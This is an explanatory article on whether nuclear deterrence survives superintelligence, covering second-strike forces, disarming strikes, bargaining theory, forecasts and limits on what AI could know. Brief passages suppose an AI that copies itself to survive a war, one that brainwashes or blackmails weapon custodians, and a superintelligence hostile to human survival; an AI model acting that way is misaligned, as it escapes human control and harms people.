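# Arguments that nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence

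## Secure second strikes and the three ways to defeat them

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking through the prospect of nuclear retaliation. It has shaped relations between the major powers since the early Cold War, and it depends on weapons that an attacker cannot reliably find, disable or intercept. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could do all three and so disarm its nuclear rivals. Others answer that the rivals would still be able to retaliate. This second position, called the survival thesis here, is that nuclear deterrence between states persists even after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

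### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. Owning nuclear weapons is not enough, because a state that kept its whole arsenal at one airfield would give an enemy a reason to strike that airfield first. When two states both have a secure second strike, they are in a condition of mutual vulnerability, in which each can destroy the other's cities no matter who strikes first, so neither gains by starting.

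Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out the standard view of mutual vulnerability in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Winter-Levy said that when nuclear states are vulnerable to each other, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who is willing to run the greater risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

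A secure second strike protects a state's territory and its government's survival far better than it protects distant interests, because nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes justify the risk. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

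Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the warheads in military stockpiles, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The table gives the chapter's January 2026 figures for four of the nine states. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest of the stockpile is in storage.

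| | United States | Russia | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 225 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | 120 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 400, all silos | 324, silos and road-mobile | 475, silos and road-mobile | none |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 | none |

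These are outside estimates, and they may become less precise because New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The treaty had required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their deployed forces.

Submarines are the hardest of these weapons to find. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and seawater is almost opaque to radar, which leaves sound as the main means of detection. Only low frequencies travel far underwater. The sea distorts them, shipping adds background noise, and designers shape propellers, hulls and machinery for silence. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, even for one another, that they sometimes collide, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Missing a single boat would matter a great deal. An American submarine can carry 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda put the average load at four or five warheads per missile, which makes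 80 to 100 warheads on one vessel. (Winter-Levy's figure of up to 200 is better read as a ceiling.)

Silo locations are known, so the missiles depend on concrete and speed for protection. Destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that silo missiles have the fastest reaction time of any launch platform and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. A government that sees an attack coming can fire them before the incoming warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Attacking silos also uses up many warheads. At one warhead per silo, a strike on the 400 American silos would consume nearly two-thirds of China's stockpile. The exchange looks worse for the defender when each of its missiles carries several warheads, because one hit destroys them all. Its leaders may then feel pressure to fire early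 in a crisis.

Road-mobile launchers are large trucks that carry a missile from one hiding place to another. Crews can park under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and can move in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. The truck is easy to destroy, so it is safe only while the attacker does not know where it is. In most unclassified modelling, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so the number of warheads needed depends on the size of that area.

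Bombers survive by leaving their bases before the missiles arrive. On an ordinary day they would have trouble taking off armed in time, because American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026), and about 300 bombs and cruise missiles are stored at the bomber bases. Parked aircraft are also exposed to much cheaper threats than ballistic missiles, as Ukraine showed when it smuggled weapons deep into Russia and attacked Russian airfields.

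The four states combine these means in different proportions. The United States relies most on the sea, with about 970 warheads deployed on submarines and 400 in silos. It has no road-mobile missiles because governments judged that the public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highways, although a congressional commission recommended in 2023 that the country consider them. Russia keeps about half of its deployed strategic warheads on land-based missiles, some of them mobile, partly because of geography. American submarines can sail directly into open ocean, but Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could listen for them.

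China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would leave it more exposed to a surprise attack than the size of its stockpile suggests. It has been changing this posture. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda describe near-continuous patrols by submarines that may carry nuclear-armed missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at roughly 600 warheads, a little below the yearbook's figure, with more in production.

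Britain deploys its nuclear weapons only on submarines. One of its four boats is always at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard, so in a surprise attack the British deterrent could depend on whether the enemy has found that boat.

### Three ways to defeat a second strike

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani divided the possible attacks on a second strike into three kinds. An attacker can destroy the weapons, cut them off from the people who order their use, or intercept them in flight.

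A disarming strike, which strategists also call a splendid first strike, would destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. The attacker must locate every submarine at sea and every mobile launcher, then hit them and every silo at nearly the same moment, since any weapon left for later may already have been fired. The attacker has even less time if the defender launches on warning, before the incoming missiles land. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, which leaves the Chinese leadership around 25 minutes to respond. Pimpale observes that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the alert took as long as before, about six minutes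 would remain to confirm the attack, decide and launch.

The second approach leaves the weapons intact and targets nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support the decision whether to launch, and carry launch orders. The United States has more than 150 such systems, including infrared satellites, ground radars, command posts and radio links. A submarine that never receives a launch order might never fire. Some states have prepared for this. Britain gives its submarine commanders sealed letters of instruction, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation if the leadership was dead.

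The remaining way to defeat a second strike is missile defence. The defender must track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads during their half-hour flight.

An attacker would probably combine all three methods, which is more threatening than any one alone. A cyberattack on command networks only has to delay the order to retaliate until the strike reaches the launchers. Interceptors that would be ineffective against a full salvo may be effective against the missiles that survive a first strike. For example, if an enemy destroyed every British submarine in port but missed the one on patrol, a defence that stopped nine warheads in ten would reduce the retaliation from 40 warheads to four.

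### How much retaliation is enough

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether four warheads would still deter. Theorists of assured destruction, whose view dominates academic work, hold that they would. They argue that once a state can deliver a handful of weapons onto cities, nothing its enemy could gain from war would be worth the loss, and the relative size of the two arsenals stops mattering. Winter-Levy illustrated the view for 80,000 Hours with an attack that destroys 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons. On current numbers, that would leave Russia about 180 deployed warheads and China about 60 from its whole stockpile, and the attacker would still lose its cities. On this view, building the means to hunt an enemy's retaliatory forces is harmful, because it frightens the enemy without making anyone safer.

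Advocates of damage limitation favour attacking or intercepting part of a rival's nuclear force in order to reduce the harm of retaliation, without expecting to abolish it. They see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They add an argument about bargaining: if an adversary believes that the United States could hold its losses down, American threats to escalate become more credible. The position has less support among academics than in government. It has long been US policy, and the employment guidance of 2020, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, commits the country to ending any war "at the lowest level of damage possible". (The same guidance speaks of limited and graduated responses, so it is no evidence that officials thought a disarming strike feasible.)

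Both sides can accept the same forecast of what a weapon will do and still disagree about its effect, because "unacceptable damage" is a political judgement that depends on the leader and on what is at stake. In peacetime, a leader considering a first strike compares losing two cities with losing none, and it is hard to think of a dispute that would justify losing two cities. In a crisis, a leader convinced that the enemy is about to fire compares losing two cities with losing twenty. Damage limitation therefore matters far more in a crisis, which is also when it is most dangerous, because the enemy can make the same calculation.

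How much AI would have to improve a first strike to affect deterrence depends on which side of this dispute is right. If assured destruction is right, AI threatens deterrence only if it makes a disarming strike almost certain to succeed. A smaller improvement would matter if the advocates of damage limitation are right. For example, raising the expected share of weapons destroyed from half to nine-tenths would change how states threaten and bargain, even without disarming any state.

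### The claim that superintelligence disarms rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it somewhat differently, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is well beyond either. Some fear, and others hope, that whoever gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Winter-Levy complained to 80,000 Hours that the phrase conflates several things. The United States had the atomic bomb for some years before the Soviet Union did, and its leaders did not use that lead to dictate terms to the world. The technical capacity to disarm a rival, the willingness to use it, and political control afterwards are separate, so an argument for the first does not establish the other two.

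Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the bluntest case that superintelligence could defeat a secure second strike. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years, or possibly only months, would let a state destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. Better sensors would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage the nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more guarded about whether this will happen. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overpowers its rivals in every other respect but their deterrents stay intact,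 from a "strategic monopoly", in which it overturns the nuclear balance and its rivals can no longer deter it. They list three possible routes to a monopoly: sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and effective missile defence. They think states will be alarmed enough by this prospect to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

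Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion without relying on unforeseen inventions. He argues that the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike are physically possible but have been too expensive. If AI took over most of the design and engineering work, it could cut those costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and a state without comparable AI could not afford to keep up. The argument depends on one state keeping a wide lead in AI through years of visible construction.

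*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, focuses on how quickly submarine detection could improve. It considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, the next American generation, had made its first deployment. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not predict dates. How much a century of progress would reveal depends on what signals a quiet submarine gives off, which the assumed rate of progress does not determine.

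## What is said to survive, and with what confidence

The survival thesis combines three claims that writers often fail to distinguish. The first is that enough nuclear weapons would survive an attack by a state with superior AI. The second is that the leaders of that state would therefore refrain from attacking. The third is that they would therefore be unable to coerce a nuclear rival over its vital interests, chiefly its territory and the survival of its government. The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first, because a war can start even when enough weapons would survive it. Nor does the third necessarily follow from the second, since a state that is safe from attack can still lose, by slower means, what it built the weapons to protect.

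### When surviving weapons do not prevent an attack

Leaders act on what they believe about an enemy's weapons, and those beliefs can be wrong. A president who wrongly believes that an AI system has located every Chinese launcher might order a strike, and discover the mistake only when the remaining launchers fire. China's second-strike capability would have been secure all along, but it would not have deterred a president who believed it wasn't.

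A government that believes its rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically out of reach. Karl Mueller, who separates what AI can do from what leaders think it can do, makes this argument in one of the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

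James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another of the papers, thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely because he sees few circumstances in which a government would think the gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Partial improvements in targeting would make such a crisis worse, because a leader who already expects war has the most to gain from limiting the damage.

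Restraint also depends on what leaders value. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, observes that an AI could scatter copies of itself and restore them after a war, so it might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side. The essay's author replies that governments differ in the same way, though less starkly. A government that places little value on its civilians needs less certainty before it attacks, and automation removes one practical reason to value them because the economy no longer needs their work.

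Leaders may also refrain from striking a rival that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, as American leaders did before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that those leaders doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, did not want another war and did not want to look like the aggressor. Because some of the restraint had causes other than fear of retaliation, the long peace between nuclear states is weaker evidence than it first appears that the threat of a second strike deters attack.

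### Wrestling matches and auctions

Even if the weapons survive and nobody attacks, the state with superior AI would have a richer economy and better conventional forces, and it might use them to extract concessions. Fearon begins his answer with the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1966 argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

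Fearon writes that an intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons resembled a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome, but that between two states with secure second strikes it resembles an auction. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or even use one or two nuclear weapons, and its opponent must then match the bid or give way. The winner is the side willing to run the greater risk, usually the one that cares more. Winter-Levy calls this the "balance of nerves". Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, both sides bear the risk of war.

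A simple calculation shows why strength matters so much less. Let V be what a state gains if its rival yields and C what it loses in a nuclear war, both compared with backing down. If standing firm leads to nuclear war with probability r and otherwise makes the rival yield, it is worth doing when (1 − r)V > rC, or r < V/(V + C). The formula does not include the size of either state's economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kim Jong Un would gain 50 by keeping power and lose 50 in a nuclear war, while an American president would gain 2 by removing him and lose 98 in a nuclear war. Kim will accept a risk of up to 50 per cent and the president only 2 per cent, so Kim can stand firm at risks that would make the president back down.

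AI could still change the result by lowering C. To outbid Kim, the president would need to get C below 2, which means preventing about 98 per cent of the expected damage, close to a disarming strike. If the stakes were closer and the president valued the prize at 20, preventing about 80 per cent would be enough. The auction argument is therefore strongest when a government's survival is at stake, and weaker in disputes such as Taiwan, where both sides may care a great deal.

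Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not give a state the means to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. His main example is North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at 1,000 times the size of the North's. Fearon argues that such a state would be almost helpless against a determined major power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor another major power's protection, but that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet has had no visible success in making North Korea stop developing its own.

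The North Korean example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. Nobody invaded the country between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, and American pressure was already failing to stop the weapons programme before it produced a weapon. China has been North Korea's treaty ally since 1961, and Seoul is within easy reach of the North's conventional missiles, as Fearon acknowledges in a note. The comparison with Russia, which resists a far richer United States, has a similar flaw, because Russia also has a large army. Both cases show that an enormous lead in wealth can bring very little leverage over a rival's vital interests, but not what would happen if the richer side also had far better AI.

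### Coercion in small steps

A stronger state might avoid the auction by never demanding anything its rival would bid high to keep. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a disarming strike would remain too uncertain to attempt, but expects a state with a large AI lead to overpower most of its nuclear rivals in time. One method is "salami-slicing", a series of demands each too small to justify nuclear risk. If the United States wanted to secure Taiwan's independence, it could build up conventional superiority step by step while its propaganda persuaded the Chinese elite that a war over the island was unwinnable. Meanwhile, plausibly deniable automated attacks would slow Chinese industry and military research. In the calculation above, V is small for China at every step, so China never has good reason to bid high, even though its losses add up to a vital interest.

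The essay concedes that nobody knows in advance which slice will provoke a nuclear response, because the threshold depends on domestic politics, personal honour and a leader's often arbitrary sense of whether the regime is in danger. One leader might absorb a great deal of pain, while another might overreact to a minor provocation. Winter-Levy, sceptical for a different reason, told 80,000 Hours that states had tried economic sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed opponents with "extremely mixed" results, though he allowed that new technologies might offer a way around nuclear weapons.

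A nuclear state can also weaken without giving in to any particular demand. The essay describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia, which has almost no capacity to compete in AI, keeps its arsenal but loses every other kind of influence. The precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991, partly because of the cost of the arms race, with its nuclear forces intact. Its collapse is good evidence that a second strike does not protect a government from internal failure, but much weaker evidence that an outside power can cause such a failure at will. The essay concludes that China's own AI industry would probably keep it safe, that Russia would be vulnerable over time, and that the smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower.

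### What nuclear weapons leave exposed

Even a fully effective deterrent may not protect everything a government wants to protect. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, and that the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win them. A state that led in AI could therefore start and win more of these wars while its rivals' arsenals stayed intact. Goldstein and Salib think this might dramatically increase warfare around the world without greatly increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

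Fearon also concedes that nuclear deterrence may not protect marginal territory, meaning land that a nuclear state values but would not risk its cities for. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory in the same way. His example is China using AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

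Allies are an intermediate case. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether a president would risk an American city for a foreign one. Stationing troops abroad makes the promise more believable, because an attack on the ally would also kill Americans. But a protector normally values an ally's survival less than its own, so it will risk less for it. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, and if the survival thesis is right, deterrence protects them only as far as a nuclear-armed ally is willing to defend them.

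The leading AI power might win fewer of these conflicts than Goldstein and Salib suppose. Fearon guesses that once more than one state has AGI, better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority.

### How sure the authors are

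The table shows how far four of these sources accept each part of the survival thesis.

| | Enough weapons survive | Leaders refrain from attacking | A nuclear rival can resist coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Very likely, if the state has prepared its forces well | Probably; the main danger is a crisis | Yes, on vital interests |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in 80,000 Hours | Probably | Probably | Largely, on vital interests |
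| Goldstein and Salib | Unsure | Yes, if the weapons survive | At home, but often not abroad |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Probably, for the larger powers | Probably | In the long run, only with its own AI |

Fearon makes the broadest claim. He defines AGI loosely enough to include superintelligence, and argues that it could undo the nuclear revolution only by making possible a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely, in part because no one could test such an operation or reliably predict its result. He makes an exception for an AI that can control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. He says he does not know what anyone could do about that, and is "not sure nuclear is even a top-five problem" in such a world. He offers several of his conclusions as guesses, and his confidence rests on his experience with the subject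 rather than on proof.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI could make military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for AI in this role, a "fog of war machine". According to Fearon, Geist also holds that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data that a disarming strike requires. Winter-Levy mentioned this argument to 80,000 Hours and said he did not know if he would go that far.

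Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out their case in the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* A later interview was titled *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. The "probably" is mostly about the speed of AI progress. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, Lalwani said, that "could really change the calculus", because rivals might not adapt in time. Even then, Winter-Levy expected political and institutional obstacles to outlast the technical ones.

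Goldstein and Salib do not take a side on whether deterrence survives. They think nuclear arsenals may resist AI because the weapons are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, missiles can run on 1950s technology, and an AI cannot directly hack a weapon that is not on a network. But it might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They say the most common mistake in the debate is underrating AI's potential, and the second most common is imagining an AI that can do anything.

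Pimpale's warning that deterrence could fail depends on one state keeping a wide lead in AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but they make an exception for a lead that opens too fast for rivals to respond. They and Pimpale might agree on what a large lead would do and disagree mainly on how likely one is. Fearon disagrees with Pimpale more deeply, believing that even a state without AGI would have many ways to keep its second strike.

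### Forecasts

Few people have estimated the probability that nuclear deterrence will survive. In July 2024 will_aldred, a user of the forecasting platform Metaculus, opened a question titled *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). In late October 2025 the forecast, based on 34 forecasters, was a 30 per cent chance that it would no longer hold. The question belongs to a series, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes unless otherwise stated that AGI does not cause human extinction, so the forecast covers only cases where humanity survives AGI. The group is also small compared with the roughly 1,900 people who had forecast the date of the first general AI system on Metaculus by October 2026. Their median was November 2030, which would put the five-year mark in late 2035.

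The words "no longer hold" could describe an arsenal that an enemy can destroy, a nuclear attack that the threat of retaliation failed to prevent, or a nuclear state that surrendered a vital interest. The 30 per cent is therefore hard to compare with any single part of the survival thesis. On a companion question, forecasters in October 2025 put the chance of a third world war within five years of AGI at 8 per cent. If the two groups of forecasters held similar views, they expected deterrence to fail mostly without a world war, perhaps because the weaker side would give way.

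Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, believes that superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence, but none of his many published forecasts about AI is about deterrence. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities for more than thirty events, including 65 per cent for AI that can do the work of a remote employee by the end of 2027, 60 per cent for the manufacture of more than a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035, and 75 per cent for world output doubling within some four-year period before the end of 2040.

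In their prediction closest to this subject, they give an 80 per cent chance that historians will agree by 2060 that humanity faced a greater than one-in-three chance, between 2025 and 2055, of an event that would kill more than 95 per cent of the people alive in 2025. They attribute most of that danger to AI. Their examples include malicious use, autonomous weapons, an engineered pathogen and a superintelligence with goals contrary to human survival, but not the loss of a second-strike capability.

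Still, Khoja may expect a much faster transformation than the forecasters on Metaculus do. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while in October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for average world growth five years after AGI was 7.4 per cent. Anyone who shares Khoja's expectations about robots and growth has reason to put the chance that deterrence fails above 30 per cent, because cheap mass production would make vast sensor networks and thousands of interceptors affordable.

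Dan Hendrycks, one of the originators of MAIM, and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". They rely less on any particular weapon than on how quickly such a state could invent and field new ones. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of that size into superintelligence before the rival caught up. They do not say how likely this is, and their case for MAIM requires only that governments fear it enough to threaten sabotage.

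## Limits on what a superintelligence could know

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on weapons that nobody has yet invented, which makes it hard to test. Fearon objects to this kind of reasoning in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, comparing it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a writer may credit AGI with any ability that physics allows, he says, the possible threats are endless and nothing can protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy such AI work everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Racing to get the technology first would make little sense, because no system of accountability could make even one's own government safe to trust with such powers. Fearon thinks it is more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

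### Threats and responses

Fearon illustrates the problem with an imagined exchange. If AGI could break into a rival's NC3 and disable it, the rival could air-gap the system, disconnecting it from outside networks. Fearon has no answer to the suggestion that AGI could then get around the air gap by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders. He doubts that physics and engineering permit a perfect missile defence, but even if AGI could build one, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, perhaps with the drugs that already get through. To the suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling, he replies that this "would really be something."

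The exchange does not prove that any of these powers is impossible, and the early responses are less secure than they look. As the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, malware has crossed air gaps on USB drives, and the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to implant bugs in them. The defender must also have its response in place before the attack. Still, under Fearon's method, anyone who expects AGI to disarm a nuclear state must name the ability it would need. Some of these abilities, such as controlling minds or sealing a border completely, go far beyond better data analysis.

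### Physics, coin flips and complexity

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that AI progress might keep accelerating but stresses that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Fearon proposes three bounds that bear on war, and concedes that none of them is tight.

Physical law is one limit on a superintelligence. It rules out faster-than-light travel, for example, but on its own does little to protect nuclear forces, because satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors break no law of physics.

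Fearon argues that AGI could not anticipate a military choice made by private randomisation, at least until the order goes out. Suppose a general chooses between several lines of attack by flipping a coin in a closed room. The enemy could in principle use classical mechanics to predict how the coin will land, but it does not have the necessary measurements.

Choosing a missile's location at random can hide it even from a superintelligence. Suppose ten mobile launchers have eight shelters each, and each crew picks a shelter by rolling an eight-sided die. A superintelligence that knows where all 80 shelters are, but has not seen the launchers move, has a one in eight chance of guessing right for any one launcher, the same as a child would. Its chance of guessing right for all ten is 1 in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion.

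Randomisation has gaps, however. The enemy could fire at all 80 shelters, though this would take 80 warheads instead of ten. It could also watch the launchers drive to their shelters, which a random choice does not prevent. And the crews must actually choose at random, because an AI system could learn their habits. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reports that some analysts expect AI to find mobile launchers partly by learning the routines and doctrine behind their movements.

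Fearon's remaining limit combines complexity with missing information. He argues that AGI will not be able to predict whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, or whether such a war would turn nuclear. The outcome depends on countless interactions that nobody can observe, and their number grows exponentially the further ahead one looks. He compares the task to predicting next week's lottery numbers.

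He applies the same reasoning to a disarming strike, but forecasting politics years ahead is harder than planning a strike. The attacker has to know where the weapons are now and where they will be for the next half-hour, so small errors have much less time to grow.

### Geist's argument from computer science

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist makes the stronger claim that no computer could combine all the sensor data a disarming strike requires. This task, called sensor fusion, involves turning readings from different instruments, such as radars, cameras and underwater microphones, into one picture of what is where. He argues that the problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer anyone could build would finish soon enough to be useful.

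In a review of Geist's book, Lin identifies two independent reasons why a superintelligence's knowledge would be limited. One is that data can be unreliable. A report of troop movements may be enemy disinformation, and a sensor may be faulty. An analyst needs a theory of the reports' reliability to decide which ones to discount, but cannot get that theory from the reports, because any data that might support it is open to the same doubt. The other reason is computational complexity. Many different arrangements of forces could have produced the same readings. Extra readings rule out some of them, but the computer must reconcile each new reading with all the others, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power.

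Sensor fusion can become much harder as sensors are added. One standard step is deciding which detections from different sensors belong to the same object. If two sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are 20! possible pairings, about 2.4 billion billion, but well-known methods find the best one quickly without trying them all. With three sensors, there are (20!)² possible matchings, or about 6 × 10³⁶. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) explains that this kind of matching problem is NP-hard in three or more dimensions (here, sensors), which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

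Geist also argues from history. According to Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he traces the dream of seeing the whole battlefield from SAGE, an American air-defence computer network of the 1950s, to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the new century to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. That period is over, and Russia and China still hide missiles by moving them on trucks. This is a good reason to distrust military forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about what far more capable machines could find.

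### Missing information and slow computation

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon proposed a more general framework for finding fundamental limits on AGI. Fearon cites it for the constraints from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also include limits from information theory in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* Their example of two people hiding a message from a superintelligence ends with a one-time pad.

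The one-time pad shows that missing information and slow computation are different obstacles. Most encryption works because decoding a message without the key would take too long, so a better method of calculation can break it. A one-time pad scrambles the message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. The scrambled text could then equally well have come from any message of that length, so no computer can tell which one the sender wrote.

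An intractable data-fusion problem is like ordinary encryption, because the answer is in the data and the defender is protected only by the difficulty of extracting it. A launcher that moved unseen to a random shelter is like the one-time pad, because the data does not contain the answer. Geist conflated the two obstacles in a radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters* (2023). He said that reasoning under uncertainty is intractable, and concluded that nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer". The conclusion is right, but it does not depend on intractability, because it would hold even if every computation were instantaneous.

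Processing data cannot add information about the launchers that the data did not contain. This is a theorem of information theory. Let X be the locations of the launchers, Y everything the attacker's sensors have recorded, and Z the result of any computation on Y. Then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much information one quantity provides about another.

In the shelter example, each die roll creates three bits of uncertainty, for a total of 30 bits across the ten launchers. Analyzing older data can't reduce this uncertainty, but a new observation can. If a satellite image narrows each launcher down to two shelters, it removes two bits of uncertainty per launcher, and the chance of guessing all ten locations rises from about one in a billion to one in 1,024.

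### Worst cases and typical cases

The computational part of Geist's argument is more vulnerable. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case, and typical cases may be easy. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, for example, but Gwern notes that people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1.9 million places, they have found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Lin raises the same objection to Geist. He writes that a computer may cope well with an average battlefield, so the question is whether its designer can safely assume that the commander will never face a worst case.

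Assuming that a problem will be easier than its theoretical worst case is riskier in war than in route planning, because the defender controls some of the data. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is usually fast, but Gwern mentions that an adversary who chooses the list can force it to run slowly. A state could also make tracking harder by adding decoys or moving its launchers in confusing ways. But it does not control the weather, civilian traffic or the attacker's choice of sensors, so it may not be able to make the problem nearly as hard as the theoretical worst case.

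An approximate answer may also be good enough. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023) describes a way to relax the matching problem for many sensors into a series of two-dimensional problems that a computer can solve quickly. *A Scalable Algorithm for Tracking an Unknown Number of Targets* (Meyer, Braca and colleagues, 2016) presents an approximate tracker that compares well with earlier methods, including some that scale worse. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of targets but only in proportion to the number of sensors.

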